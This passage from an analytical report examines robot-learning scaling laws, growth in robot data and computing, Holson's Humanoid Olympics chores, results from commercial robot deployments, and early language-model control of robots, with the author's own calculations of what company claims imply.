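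In industrial tasks, the room may never change, but the tolerances are tight. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation and counted completed tasks. One task was to put a square peg into a square hole, and each extra demonstration helped less when the clearance was smaller. The table gives their exponents and the number of demonstrations that their fitted curves imply for success rates of 50% and 90%.

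| Clearance | α | Demonstrations for 50% | Demonstrations for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 350 | 3,300 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 640 | 10,000 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 1,400 | 36,000 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 5,300 | 25 million |

The calculation assumes base-2 logarithms, which make the paper's two sets of coefficients agree. The largest numbers are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used datasets such as 200 and 2,000 demonstrations. Even so, a tight fit seems to require far more data when the success rate has to be high. Tightening the fit from 10 mm to 4 mm takes 15 times the data at 50% success and several thousand times at 90%.

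Xu and colleagues fitted a second law to the data needed for a given success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations, P is the clearance, and m, n and c are constants. As P approaches c, N goes to infinity, so no amount of data will get the robot below that clearance. For the standard setup, c was 2.35 mm. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm, while changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator, a scripted program, made two small corrections before inserting the peg, which made it hard for the policy to infer the next action from the images. A more direct script succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts were better examples. Training on them allowed tighter clearances than any amount of the original data could. None of this has yet been tested on a real robot.

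### Studies that measure prediction error

The largest dataset belongs to a company, Generalist AI, whose *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports training on 270,000 hours of manipulation recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company trained models on different amounts of this data, trained them further on particular sets of tasks, such as handling clothes, and then measured their error in predicting the next action. The error followed a power law in the number of recorded movements. Generalist AI uses the curve to estimate how much more data a customer's task needs, so it has a commercial interest both in the curve being accurate and in customers believing it.

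Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, which announces the successor to GEN-0, claims that GEN-0 showed for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics. Lin and colleagues and Sartor and Thompson had published their studies about a year before GEN-0. The company's contribution was larger scale, but its result concerns prediction error and comes from data that outsiders can't check.

GEN-1 came out five months after GEN-0. According to The Robot Report, Generalist AI claimed an average success rate of 99% on tasks where earlier models achieved 64%. By then the company had more than 500,000 hours of data. If the growth in data alone had cut the failure rate from 36% to 1%, α would have to be 5.8, about 20 times the average in the meta-analysis. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better training methods or the hour of robot data that the company collected for each task. Scaling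 laws describe what happens when a developer changes one input and keeps the method fixed, but companies change inputs and methods together.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, studied computing instead of data. Their world models predict how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. To act, the robot's planning software searches for movements whose predicted result looks most like a photograph of the goal. The team at Meta trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters (adjustable values) on 23 public datasets and measured prediction error on scenes outside the training data. The best results followed

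L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is training computing, E is now the error that remains at unlimited computing, and A, α and γ are constants. In this law the exponent itself changes as C grows. The researchers fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters and then used it to predict the errors of the two larger ones. It was two to three times more accurate than an ordinary power law. Few robot studies have tested their curves this way.

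The same curve suggests that more computing would now reduce error only slightly. With the published constants, the largest training run comes within about 3% of the minimum error on recordings of real robots and 7% in simulated kitchens. But the minimum fell when Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict further ahead.

They also checked whether better prediction led to better performance. In simulation, the robot could reach for a position once the model had been trained with about 10²⁰ operations, but it couldn't push an object towards a target until about 10²². On a real robot arm, success at lifting an object rose from 30% with the 4-billion-parameter model to 50% with the 8-billion one, although the prediction error was already close to its minimum. On pick-and-place, the larger model succeeded only 27% of the time.

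Lower prediction error also doesn't always mean better performance. Before the team changed the training, models with lower prediction error were often no better at moving around an obstacle, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a billion. Xu and colleagues rejected prediction error as a measure because it didn't reliably track success. *Physical AI* cites an earlier experiment in which the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error performed significantly worse than the version that completed the most tasks. Generalist AI's curve is therefore good evidence that its models learn from more data, but weaker evidence of how much better they will get at tasks such as folding shirts.

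### A scaling law has no clock

Unlike Moore's law, a scaling law relates error to data or computing, so it can't give a date until someone adds a forecast of how quickly those inputs will grow. If data double every d years, then after t years

E(t) = E(0) × 2^(−αt/d)

and the error halves every d/α years. With α at 0.25, halving the error takes 16 times the data, or four doublings. With α at 0.5, it takes four times the data, or two doublings.

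| α | Data needed to halve the error | Halving time if data double every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 (unfamiliar tasks) | About 90 times | 3.2 years | 6.5 years | 13 years |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 0.389 (familiar tasks) | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |

A scaling law can therefore produce something like a Moore's law, with the error falling exponentially over time, as long as data grow exponentially. If the data's doubling time shrinks, progress accelerates even though the scaling law hasn't changed. But if a company has the same number of people collecting data every year, its dataset grows only linearly. With α at 0.25, the error would fall to half its year-one level after 16 years of collecting and to a quarter after 256 years.

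At these halving times, more data alone is a slow route to the reliability robots need. The best success rate averaged 67% across the experiments that Sartor and Thompson collected. Reaching 99% means cutting failures from 33% to 1%, which would take about 320,000 times the data at their average exponent, or 18 years if the data doubled every year. At an exponent of 0.5, it would take about 1,100 times the data, or ten years. Neither figure is a forecast, because the typical experiment covered only a tenfold range and better methods can lower k or raise α.

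### How fast data and computing have grown

The table gives the hours of recorded robot actions in some well-known collections. Zholus and colleagues counted the hours in the public ones, including only what they could obtain and verify. Generalist AI reported its own figures.

| Collection | Date | Hours | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (nine of its datasets) | 2023 | 2,677 | Yes |
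| DROID | 2024 | 138 | Yes |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,734 | Yes |
| Generalist AI, GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | No |
| Generalist AI, GEN-1 | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | No |
| 23 public datasets combined | October 2026 | 6,692 | Yes |

The growth rate depends on which rows we compare. AgiBot World in 2025 was barely larger than the Open X-Embodiment datasets of 2023. The largest collection grew a hundredfold in the roughly two years between those datasets and GEN-0, doubling about every four months. Part of that jump came from a change in what people count as robot data. Generalist AI collects much of its data with "data hands", pincers that people wear while they work, according to the press report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Most of the hours in the public datasets come from actual robots.

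Generalist AI's dataset nearly doubled in the five months between its two models, a doubling time of just under six months. The company added about 46,000 hours of data a month. If it keeps adding the same amount each month, the next doubling will take 11 months and the one after that 22.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited in *Physical AI*, estimates that the largest teleoperation datasets contain about one year of robot experience, while a person would need some 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train vision-language models. Closing that gap would take nearly 17 doublings of the robot data. Generalist AI's 500,000 hours equal 57 years of experience, which would leave about 11 doublings. Collecting the rest would take about five years if the dataset kept doubling every six months, but almost 1,600 years at a constant 46,000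 hours a month.

Robots may not need 100,000 years of experience. Vision-language-action models get much of their knowledge of objects and words from web data, and people learn to use their hands in a few years. On the other hand, robot data are repetitive. Each recording has thousands of nearly identical images, and *Physical AI* notes that even for language models, the benefit of repeating data falls rapidly after about four repetitions. Goldberg's ratio shows how far robotics is from the conditions in which language models improved, but not how much data would be enough.

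The computing used to train robot models appears to have grown more steadily. Epoch AI's trend line for manipulation models rises from 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations at the start of 2018 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, doubling every five and a half months. Computing for the largest AI models in other fields grew slightly faster and was a hundred times greater by the end of the period. With the average computing exponent of 0.141, the growth for manipulation models implies that error halves every 3.3 years.

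Growth looks less steady in the individual models than in the trend line. The two systems with the most computing in Epoch AI's data, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations each, date from 2022 and used Google's language model PaLM to choose actions. Google DeepMind's RT-2 used 5.7 × 10²³ in 2023, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 used almost the same amount two years later. Epoch AI's totals include the computing that went into any borrowed language or vision model, so much of the growth since 2018 came from roboticists adopting large models that other teams had built. This gave them a quick one-time increase, after which they had to wait for larger models or pay for more training of their own.

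### Ways round the data gap

Robot data are expensive because, unlike text, they don't exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow* that the number of combinations of physical conditions also multiplies. Ten objects, ten kinds of lighting and ten grippers make 1,000 combinations, and examples of each condition on its own don't cover them. Developers are trying several cheaper sources of data, and most combine more than one.

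Simulation is by far the fastest way to produce training data. In 11 hours, NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated trajectories for its GR00T N1 model, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. That almost equals the recorded actions in all 23 public datasets that Zholus and colleagues combined. Simulated data can also replace real data in some cases. *Physical AI* describes how a model trained only on 630,000 simulated trajectories matched π0, Physical Intelligence's well-known model, which was trained largely on data from real robots. In another study, adding simulated data to real data raised real-world performance by an average of 38%.

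These successes come mostly from tasks where the shapes and positions of objects decide the outcome, such as picking up a rigid object. Simulators model friction and soft materials much less accurately. A simulated part may slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam, so the policy learns a movement that fails on the real robot. A study of robots pushing objects found that simulated data increased success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. Simulation therefore seems to lower the error for a given amount of real data without removing the need for more real data.

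World models could cover materials that are hard to simulate, because they learn from recordings instead of equations. DreamGen started with real demonstrations of one pick-and-place task in one room, generated videos of a humanoid doing other things, and worked out the movements from the videos. After training on the videos and movements, the humanoid could perform 22 new behaviours. Another team used a robot's real attempts to improve a world model and then trained the robot inside it. This raised the robot's success rate by 39 percentage points, more than training on the successful real attempts alone did.

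A world model trained on successful demonstrations has few failures to learn from, so it tends to predict that whatever the robot does will work. Its errors also build up over long predictions, and a policy that trains inside it may learn to exploit them. World models need real robot data, so they can extend a dataset but can't replace it. The RoboJEPA result suggests that existing public data may already limit how good world models get.

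Recording people on video is the easiest way to collect data on real physical interaction. In the EgoMimic study, an hour of recording with head-mounted cameras produced about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of teleoperation. Adding an hour of the human data also improved the policy more than adding an hour of robot data. However, the researchers had built the robot to resemble a person and used the same sensors on both, and ordinary web video lacks that match. Video also doesn't record how hard someone squeezes a sponge, and a two-fingered gripper can't copy everything a hand does.

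Data factories hire people to produce recordings. The slowest method is teleoperation, which needs a robot and an operator for every hour recorded. For the DROID dataset, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 76,000 trajectories. Handheld grippers cost a few hundred dollars and don't need a robot. Three people used them to collect 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places in 12 person-hours. Recording in many places is useful, given the finding that new places matter more than repetition. But the grippers don't record the arm's joints, so a robot may be unable to reach the positions that a person reached, and most versions don't record force. Generalist AI's half a million hours show that the method can grow quickly, but every hour adds labor costs.

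Robots that customers already own could collect data while they work. If each of the 5,215 humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025 recorded 1,000 hours a year, the total would be ten times Generalist AI's dataset. The robots would have to be doing varied and useful manipulation, though, and most humanoids are still in laboratories or on stages. A large fleet didn't make Tesla's driving software improve quickly, and a fleet that repeats one job collects the same situations again and again. (Whether such data make robots more useful, so that customers buy more of them, is a separate question about feedback.)

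Nie and colleagues suggest storing new skills outside the network, so that each robot keeps a library of tested behaviours and doesn't need retraining for every new task. They propose that errors on future tasks will fall as a power law in reusable experience, which excludes recordings that the robot can't apply elsewhere. Reusable experience is a more sensible measure than hours of data, but the power law is still a hypothesis, with a proposed test.

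### Could spare computing produce a sudden catch-up?

At the average computing exponent of 0.141, a hundredfold increase in computing, enough to match the largest AI models, would cut the error roughly in half. Robotics would normally take about three years to increase its computing that much. If one company did it in a single year, a chart of errors over time would steepen, and a forecaster extrapolating from the last few points would conclude that progress was accelerating. Afterwards, robot models could grow only as fast as the largest AI models, and the curve would return to about its old slope.

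The size of the jump is very uncertain. Sartor and Thompson have only one source on computing, and its exponents range from 0.05 to 0.304 across groups of tasks, so a hundredfold increase in computing could cut the error by anything from a fifth to three quarters. Each of the experiments in that source also used fewer than 10²⁰ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than the largest manipulation models used.

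A shortage of data could prevent the jump altogether. Researchers found that language models and their training data should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computing calls for about ten times the data and a model ten times as large. Without the extra data, more computing may help little. On the RoboJEPA curve, even unlimited computing would reduce prediction error by only a few per cent. Companies with large private datasets are in a better position. Generalist AI's is about 75 times as large as the 23 public ones combined, so the company may already have enough data for such a run.

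The robot also has to run the larger model fast enough to act in time. The 8-billion-parameter RoboJEPA takes several seconds to plan a few movements, even with several graphics chips in a data centre. A model ten times as large would be too slow for a robot to catch a slipping plate, unless its developers sped it up or trained a smaller model to copy it.

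## Robots doing household and warehouse tasks

A scaling law can estimate how much more data will help, but a hotel or warehouse manager wants to know which jobs a robot can do now and how often it succeeds. Since 2022, robots have gone from moving single objects around a test kitchen to folding towels and packing orders for paying customers. The rate of progress is hard to measure because each company chooses its own tasks and usually scores its own robots. Karol Hausman, cofounder of the robot-model company Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". In this section, a generation is a version of the model that controls the robot, and the measures are success rate, speed and sometimes hours of work without help.

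### From RT-1 to the newest models

Google's RT-1, from December 2022, was a small network with 35 million parameters. To train it, people spent 17 months teleoperating 13 robots through more than 130,000 short tasks, such as picking up objects and putting them in drawers. Google reported that RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on more than 700 instructions it had trained on.

RT-2 followed in July 2023 and was trained on the same recordings. But it started as a large model already trained on web images and text, and even its smallest version had 5 billion parameters, over 140 times as many as RT-1. According to Understanding AI, the robot sent RT-2 a camera image and a question, such as what to do next to move a can of Coke. RT-2 returned eight numbers, which mainly set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opened. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle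 repeated, sometimes dozens of times per task. In one test the robot moved the can to a photo of Taylor Swift, whom RT-2 could recognize from its web training even though she appeared nowhere in the robot data.

RT-2's movements were jerky because the smallest version produced about five actions a second, and a robot ideally needs 50. Five members of the team left Google and founded Physical Intelligence with two others. According to Physical Intelligence, its first model, π0 (October 2024), had a 3-billion-parameter base and learned partly from the company's recordings of eight different robots. The π models generate up to 50 actions at once by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines the whole sequence in parallel, so the robot doesn't have to wait for each new command.

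π0.5 (April 2025) was the first of the series to work in unfamiliar homes. It trained on data from about 104 homes and tidied new ones almost as well as a model trained on the test homes themselves, Rivière and Denain found, though it often needed more than one try. With π0.6 (November 2025), the company added learning from experience. In a method that Amin and colleagues call RECAP, the robot practises a task and an expert takes over when it goes wrong. The training then labels actions by their "advantage", which is how much better things turned out than expected, so the model can learn to favour the good ones.

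Two rivals have taken different approaches. The Daily Upside reported that in August 2026 Generalist AI showed GEN-1.5, which learned simple tasks such as stacking cups from short video demonstrations. The humanoid maker Figure announced Helix 02 in January 2026. It uses three networks, which reason about the task, connect all the sensors to all the motors, and control the whole body. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints Figure's claim that a robot used Helix 02 to carry out 61 actions without help in a four-minute task.

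A video like Figure's shows that a robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. If each of the 61 actions had to work the first time and had a 99% chance of doing so, the robot would finish the task in 54% of attempts. At 95% per action, it would finish in only 4% of attempts, but a team could still record a perfect take in about 25 tries.

### Which generations did the same tasks?

Developers have published several comparisons in which both models did the same tasks:

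| Comparison | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 and RT-2 | Situations new to the robot | Success rose from 32% to 62% |
| π0.5 and π0.6 | Packing orders at a partner's sites | Success rose; both rates seem to be above 85% |
| Without and with RECAP | Some of Physical Intelligence's hardest tasks | Failures roughly halved; output per hour more than doubled |
| Earlier models and GEN-1 | Generalist AI's chosen tasks | Success rose from 64% to 99% |

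No two rows use the same tasks, so the gains can't be combined into a growth rate for the whole series. RT-2 cut failures from 68% to 38% in about seven and a half months. Failures would halve every nine months if that pace continued, but the estimate rests on two data points. The order-packing partner told Physical Intelligence that it had seen a significant improvement with each model from π0 to π0.6, "with no signs of slowing down". Success rates for all three models on its packing tasks would be much stronger evidence, because it takes at least three generations to tell whether the pace is changing.

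A public test could fill the gap. RoboArena, described in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, runs tournaments between robot policies and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. If the standard chess formula applies, a policy rated 400 points above another should win about 10 of every 11 comparisons. Keeping old policies in the tournament would show how much better new ones are, but only in relative terms, because Elo ratings have no true zero. RoboArena also depends on volunteers, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams left assigned evaluations unfinished.

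Existing comparisons suggest that broad training helps even a robot that will only do one job. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained for a single task. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, by the roboticist Benjie Holson, challenged developers to get robots to do 15 chores, partly because he thought robot kickboxing was a poor guide to robots' usefulness. He chose chores he thought robots couldn't do with existing methods. Most robots at the time had no sense of touch, little control over individual fingers and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 cm. To win a medal for a chore, a team had to be the first to send him an uncut, real-time video of a general-purpose robot doing it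 by itself, taking no more than ten times as long as he did.

Physical Intelligence (PI) announced its results three and a half months later. The table shows who had done each chore by early 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (nobody) | Self-closing pull door (PI) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (PI) | Turn a sock inside out (PI) | Hang a dress shirt (nobody) |
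| Tools | Clean a window (PI) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (PI) | Use a key (PI, with easier rules) |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag (PI) | Peel an orange (PI, but with a banned tool) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (PI) | Clean peanut butter off the gripper (PI) | Wash a greasy pan (PI) |

The company completed 10 of the 15 tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* says 11, which must include peeling an orange. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) does not count that task as a success, because the robot's gripper could not peel an orange without a tool. A strict judge might count only nine, because the company's robot picked a key up from a table. Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand and the robot to line up the right one without putting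 them down, and he still lists that version as unclaimed.

Holson had expected the hardest chores to take a year or a year and a half, but he overestimated the hardware they needed. He thought spreading peanut butter required force sensors and turning a sock required many-fingered hands, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras and simple pincers. A camera close to the fingers lets the model judge force from how much the rubber, the bread or the knife bends. Holson had put the dress shirt 3 to 10 years away because it is hard to build a strong hand small enough to fit in a sleeve, and the company's gripper is indeed too wide.

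The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A team with that success rate has about a 97% chance of filming at least one success in five attempts, so a medal shows that a robot can do a chore but is weak evidence that it can do it reliably. The robots took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost every task, according to Understanding AI. Physical Intelligence says it could have done more to raise the success rate, and that the robots got 72% of the way through a task on average.

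Each chore also needed its own training. People teleoperated the robot through 176 successful examples of turning a sock, which produced about eight hours of data, and most other tasks took less than nine hours. That is little work for a factory that wants one job done for years, but a lot for a household with hundreds of chores. The company gave the same training to an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, which never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. The few hours of training worked only because the robot's own model had already learned a lot about moving objects from other tasks.

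If each new generation halved failures, as RECAP roughly did on some tasks, raising the success rate from 52% to above 99% would take six generations. Physical Intelligence released π0.5 and π0.6 about seven months apart, and at that pace six generations would take around three and a half years. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether failures would keep halving, and it covers only chores the robot has practised.

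The Chinese company Robotera (also translated as Star Motion Era) has since claimed faster times. According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, its robot peeled an orange without tools in 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's robot took 2 minutes 46 seconds with a tool. Robotera also used 120 training examples to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out, compared with Physical Intelligence's 176. Holson's pages don't confirm Robotera's win.

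### A harder set of chores

In January 2026 Holson set 15 more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, sorting a poker hand while holding it, and getting into a car and buckling up. The hardest may be putting on a duvet cover. A robot has 46 minutes to do it, ten times as long as Holson needed. Understanding AI reported that nobody had announced a solution to any of the 15 by early September. None seems to have appeared since.

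The two sets of chores differ too much in difficulty to show a slowdown, even though robots had ten successes on the first set in three and a half months and none on the second in more than seven. Several of the new chores require speed as well as dexterity. Companies may also have stopped trying, since Physical Intelligence treated the first set as a side project and customers don't pay for skills such as yo-yo tricks. The rules matter too. A robot running π0.5 had already made a bed, but Holson asks for two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. Some independent evidence does suggest that the new chores are hard. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that robots struggled to hammer nails at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026.

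### Where robots work on their own

Rivière and Denain's survey for Epoch AI gives a broader picture than any competition. They defined 14 tasks, looked for the best robot at each, and assigned each task to one of five stages: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production. The table shows where the 11 tasks that involve handling objects stood in February 2026.

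| Task | Stage | Speed compared with a person | Shown with new objects or places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied items | Production | Close to human | Thousands of item types, in controlled settings |
| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | 4 times slower | No |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 on jeans | Yes, new homes and garments |
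| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Slow; videos often sped up as much as tenfold | Yes, new homes |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | From 40% slower to more than 4 times slower | In part |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | About 10 times slower | No |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Up to 2 times slower | No |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits | 3 to 5 times slower | No |
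| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | 27 seconds per plug in an easier setting | Nobody has tried the full task |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | 2.5 times slower on a sandwich | No |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | No figure | No |

Only one of the 11 tasks is in production. The other three tasks in the survey involve moving around: carrying a person through a building, delivering food and inspecting things underwater. All three are at least in pilot use. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to how much error the tasks tolerate. An error of 10 cm is acceptable when a robot crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

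The survey assigns each task a stage based on its own definition of the task, and some definitions are demanding. For cooking, a robot must learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had shown it could do. A robot called Zippy already cooks meat in professional kitchens at about 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients. Furniture assembly looks further off, since in the best demonstration a robot held planks in place while a person put in all the screws.

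The survey also shows how easily a video can mislead. Physical Intelligence's robot rotated its key to match the keyhole without looking at it, which suggests the robot had trained on those particular locks.

### Results from workplaces

Robots come closest to human equivalence in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed and signals for help when it can't handle one. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, and costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put reliability in such warehouses above 99%, possibly at 99.9%. People have arranged the work around both robots. Vulcan operates in an area without people, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right spot.

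Evidence for newer deployments comes mainly from the companies that sell the robots or models:

| Job | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels for 10 commercial clients | 200,000 in three months, 99% of acceptable quality | DYNA Robotics |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% success at human speed | CATL, the battery maker that uses the robots |
| Laundry at a dry cleaner's | 92% autonomous | Physical Intelligence |
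| Packing warehouse orders | 165 items an hour | Physical Intelligence |
| Sorting packages | 250,000 packages | Figure |
| Picking boxes in a pharmacy warehouse | About 40 seconds per item | A journalist who visited |

DYNA has the strongest evidence for continuous work. In a 24-hour test, its robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. One day without intervention shows only, with 95% confidence, that the robot needs help less than once every eight hours. To show that it needs help less than once every 160 hours, a plausible standard for laundry, DYNA would need a 20-day run without intervention. Napkins and towels are also the easiest items to fold because they vary little.

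The dry cleaner's robot, built by Weave Robotics, handled more varied work and needed more help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the robot ran by itself 92% of the time. At that rate, a person would control it for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One helper could in theory look after 12 such robots if no two ever needed help at once.

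Figure's total of 250,000 packages doesn't indicate how many the robots handled incorrectly. Figure claimed 95% accuracy in an earlier one-hour demonstration. At that rate, the robots would have handled 12,500 of the 250,000 packages incorrectly.

The pharmacy robot, made by the Chinese company Galbot, is the only one in the table whose speed an outsider reported. It took boxes off a shelf and dropped them down a chute, which a person can do in a few seconds. Galbot told Understanding AI that newer deployments are twice as fast. But the company had to retrain the robot for every new product the warehouse stocked.

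### New objects, longer jobs

The need to retrain for each new product is the biggest obstacle to a robot that can take over a person's job. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's results might not hold with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. If a chore needs nine hours of recording in one setting, the next step would take 90 hours, about two weeks of full-time work, and the one after that more than five months. Understanding AI argues that conventional machines mostly do the single tasks that are worth great effort to automate already, so the new models have to be worth their cost on varied work.

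Differences in practice also explain why published success rates for housework vary so much. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's 48% failure rate is for chores its robots had practised for hours.

Task length also limits what robots can do. The most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people a few minutes at most, while a worker may spend a day painting a room. Errors compound over a job that long, and the robot has to keep track of what it has already done. As of early September 2026, Physical Intelligence's most recent model had a memory of up to 15 minutes, which it stored by compressing its observations into text. A robot that takes 4 to 10 times as long as a person would do only about one and a half to four minutes of human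 work in that time.

Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, isn't worried about this. He thinks robotics companies should supply skills for tasks that take five to ten minutes and leave long-range planning to makers of general AI models. Understanding AI objects that planning is hard to separate from physical skills, because people often learn something partway through a job that changes the plan. Someone fitting a kitchen cabinet may discover that the wall isn't straight, and a planner that never handles the cabinet might not find out in time.

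Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem than transfer to new objects and places, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But to match an eight-hour human shift in that time, a robot can be at most 2.5 times slower than a person. They found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower, which gives two to seven hours' worth of human work a day. Speed matters less at home, where laundry can take all afternoon. Rivière and Denain think a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000.

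### How experts read the pace

Holson is the clearest case of an expert surprised by the results. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, because robots were doing useful things in demonstrations much sooner than he expected. He still regards reliability and safety as the main bottlenecks. Others have been more optimistic, such as Rintamaki, who argued in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could handle objects at human speed and with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026. The results published by early September were far from that, since even practised chores averaged 52% reliability at a fraction of human speed.

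After interviewing many roboticists, Understanding AI concluded that the remaining problems will take many years and perhaps decades to solve. The roboticist Minas Liarokapis expects robots that can do dexterous work in homes to be more than ten years away, according to Value the Markets' *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia*. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said in early 2026 that robots might enter homes in five to ten years. Robots may be used in factories sooner. A cofounder of Spirit AI, whose robots work at CATL, told The Daily Upside that commercial use could begin within a year or two.

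These forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they refer to different achievements. Holson gives six years as a minimum for home robots in general, while Understanding AI forecasts decades to overcome all the obstacles, including handling long jobs and making the machines affordable and safe. The optimists have better evidence on how fast robots learn a new skill, since eight hours of practice was enough for the sock task. But the best precedent for how long it takes to make a skill dependable favours the sceptics. Holson himself cites the many years between Waymo's first drives on public roads and its taxi service.

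## Language models controlling robot arms and humanoids

Physical Intelligence needed about eight hours of recordings to teach its robot to turn a sock inside out. A general language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can attempt a new task without any recordings, because it can already recognize a sock and work out from camera images where to move the gripper. Robocurve, a company that tests robots, estimates that the best language models' ability to do real-world tasks through robots doubles every 54 days, the fastest improvement anyone has claimed for robots. That rate is about 11 times as fast as METR's estimate for Tesla's self-driving software, and it would multiply ability 108-fold in a year. In this section, a generation is a new version of the language model, and the measures cover success rate, speed and cost, mostly on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

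### What doubles every 54 days?

The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber attributes the 54-day doubling time to The Economist's *The World Ahead 2027*. Infobae, which carried another Economist article in Spanish, gives a rounder figure of two months and doesn't name Robocurve. That rounding reduces a year's growth from 108-fold to 64-fold.

Neither account explains what doubles, which models and dates the estimate covers, or how uncertain it is. Robocurve itself does not appear to have published a description of the method. Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, a profile of the company by the start-up programme that backs it, doesn't mention the estimate. It says that two people founded Robocurve in 2026, released free software for testing models on robots, and ran a first pilot with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Robocurve has therefore been running its own tests for less than a year, though it could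 have extended the series further back by testing older models.

The success rate can't be what doubles, at least not for long. Robocurve's cofounder Jay Chooi said that on one task, placing a block in a bowl, success jumped from 5% with Fable 5 to 95% with Astra, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The next model can add only five percentage points. The same jump also gives very different growth rates in different units:

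| Unit | Growth from 5% to 95% success | Doublings | Time needed at 54 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 19 times | 4.2 | 7.5 months |
| Mean time between failures, if failures come at a constant rate | 58 times | 5.9 | 10 months |
| Successes per failure | 361 times | 8.5 | 15 months |

Robocurve may have used a measure like METR's time horizon, which has no upper limit. If so, and if failures come at a constant rate, going from 50% to 99% success would take 6.1 doublings, which is 11 months at the estimated pace and ten years at Tesla's.

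Language models could plausibly improve at robotics suddenly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How frontier AI models could leapfrog robotics progress* argued in August 2026 that language models and robotics were only weakly connected, because robotics companies were training their own models on their own data, starting from small language models that already understood instructions and objects well enough. But it suggested that above some threshold, the largest models might be able to control robots themselves. Astra came out the next month and seems to have crossed that threshold for simple tasks. An exponential curve fitted to a few points on either side of the threshold would give a very short doubling time, which might not last because models can cross the threshold only once.

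### How a language model moves an arm

In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model only for planning. The model could break the task of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, but separate software had to produce the movements. For many tasks, producing the movements turned out to be harder than planning them.

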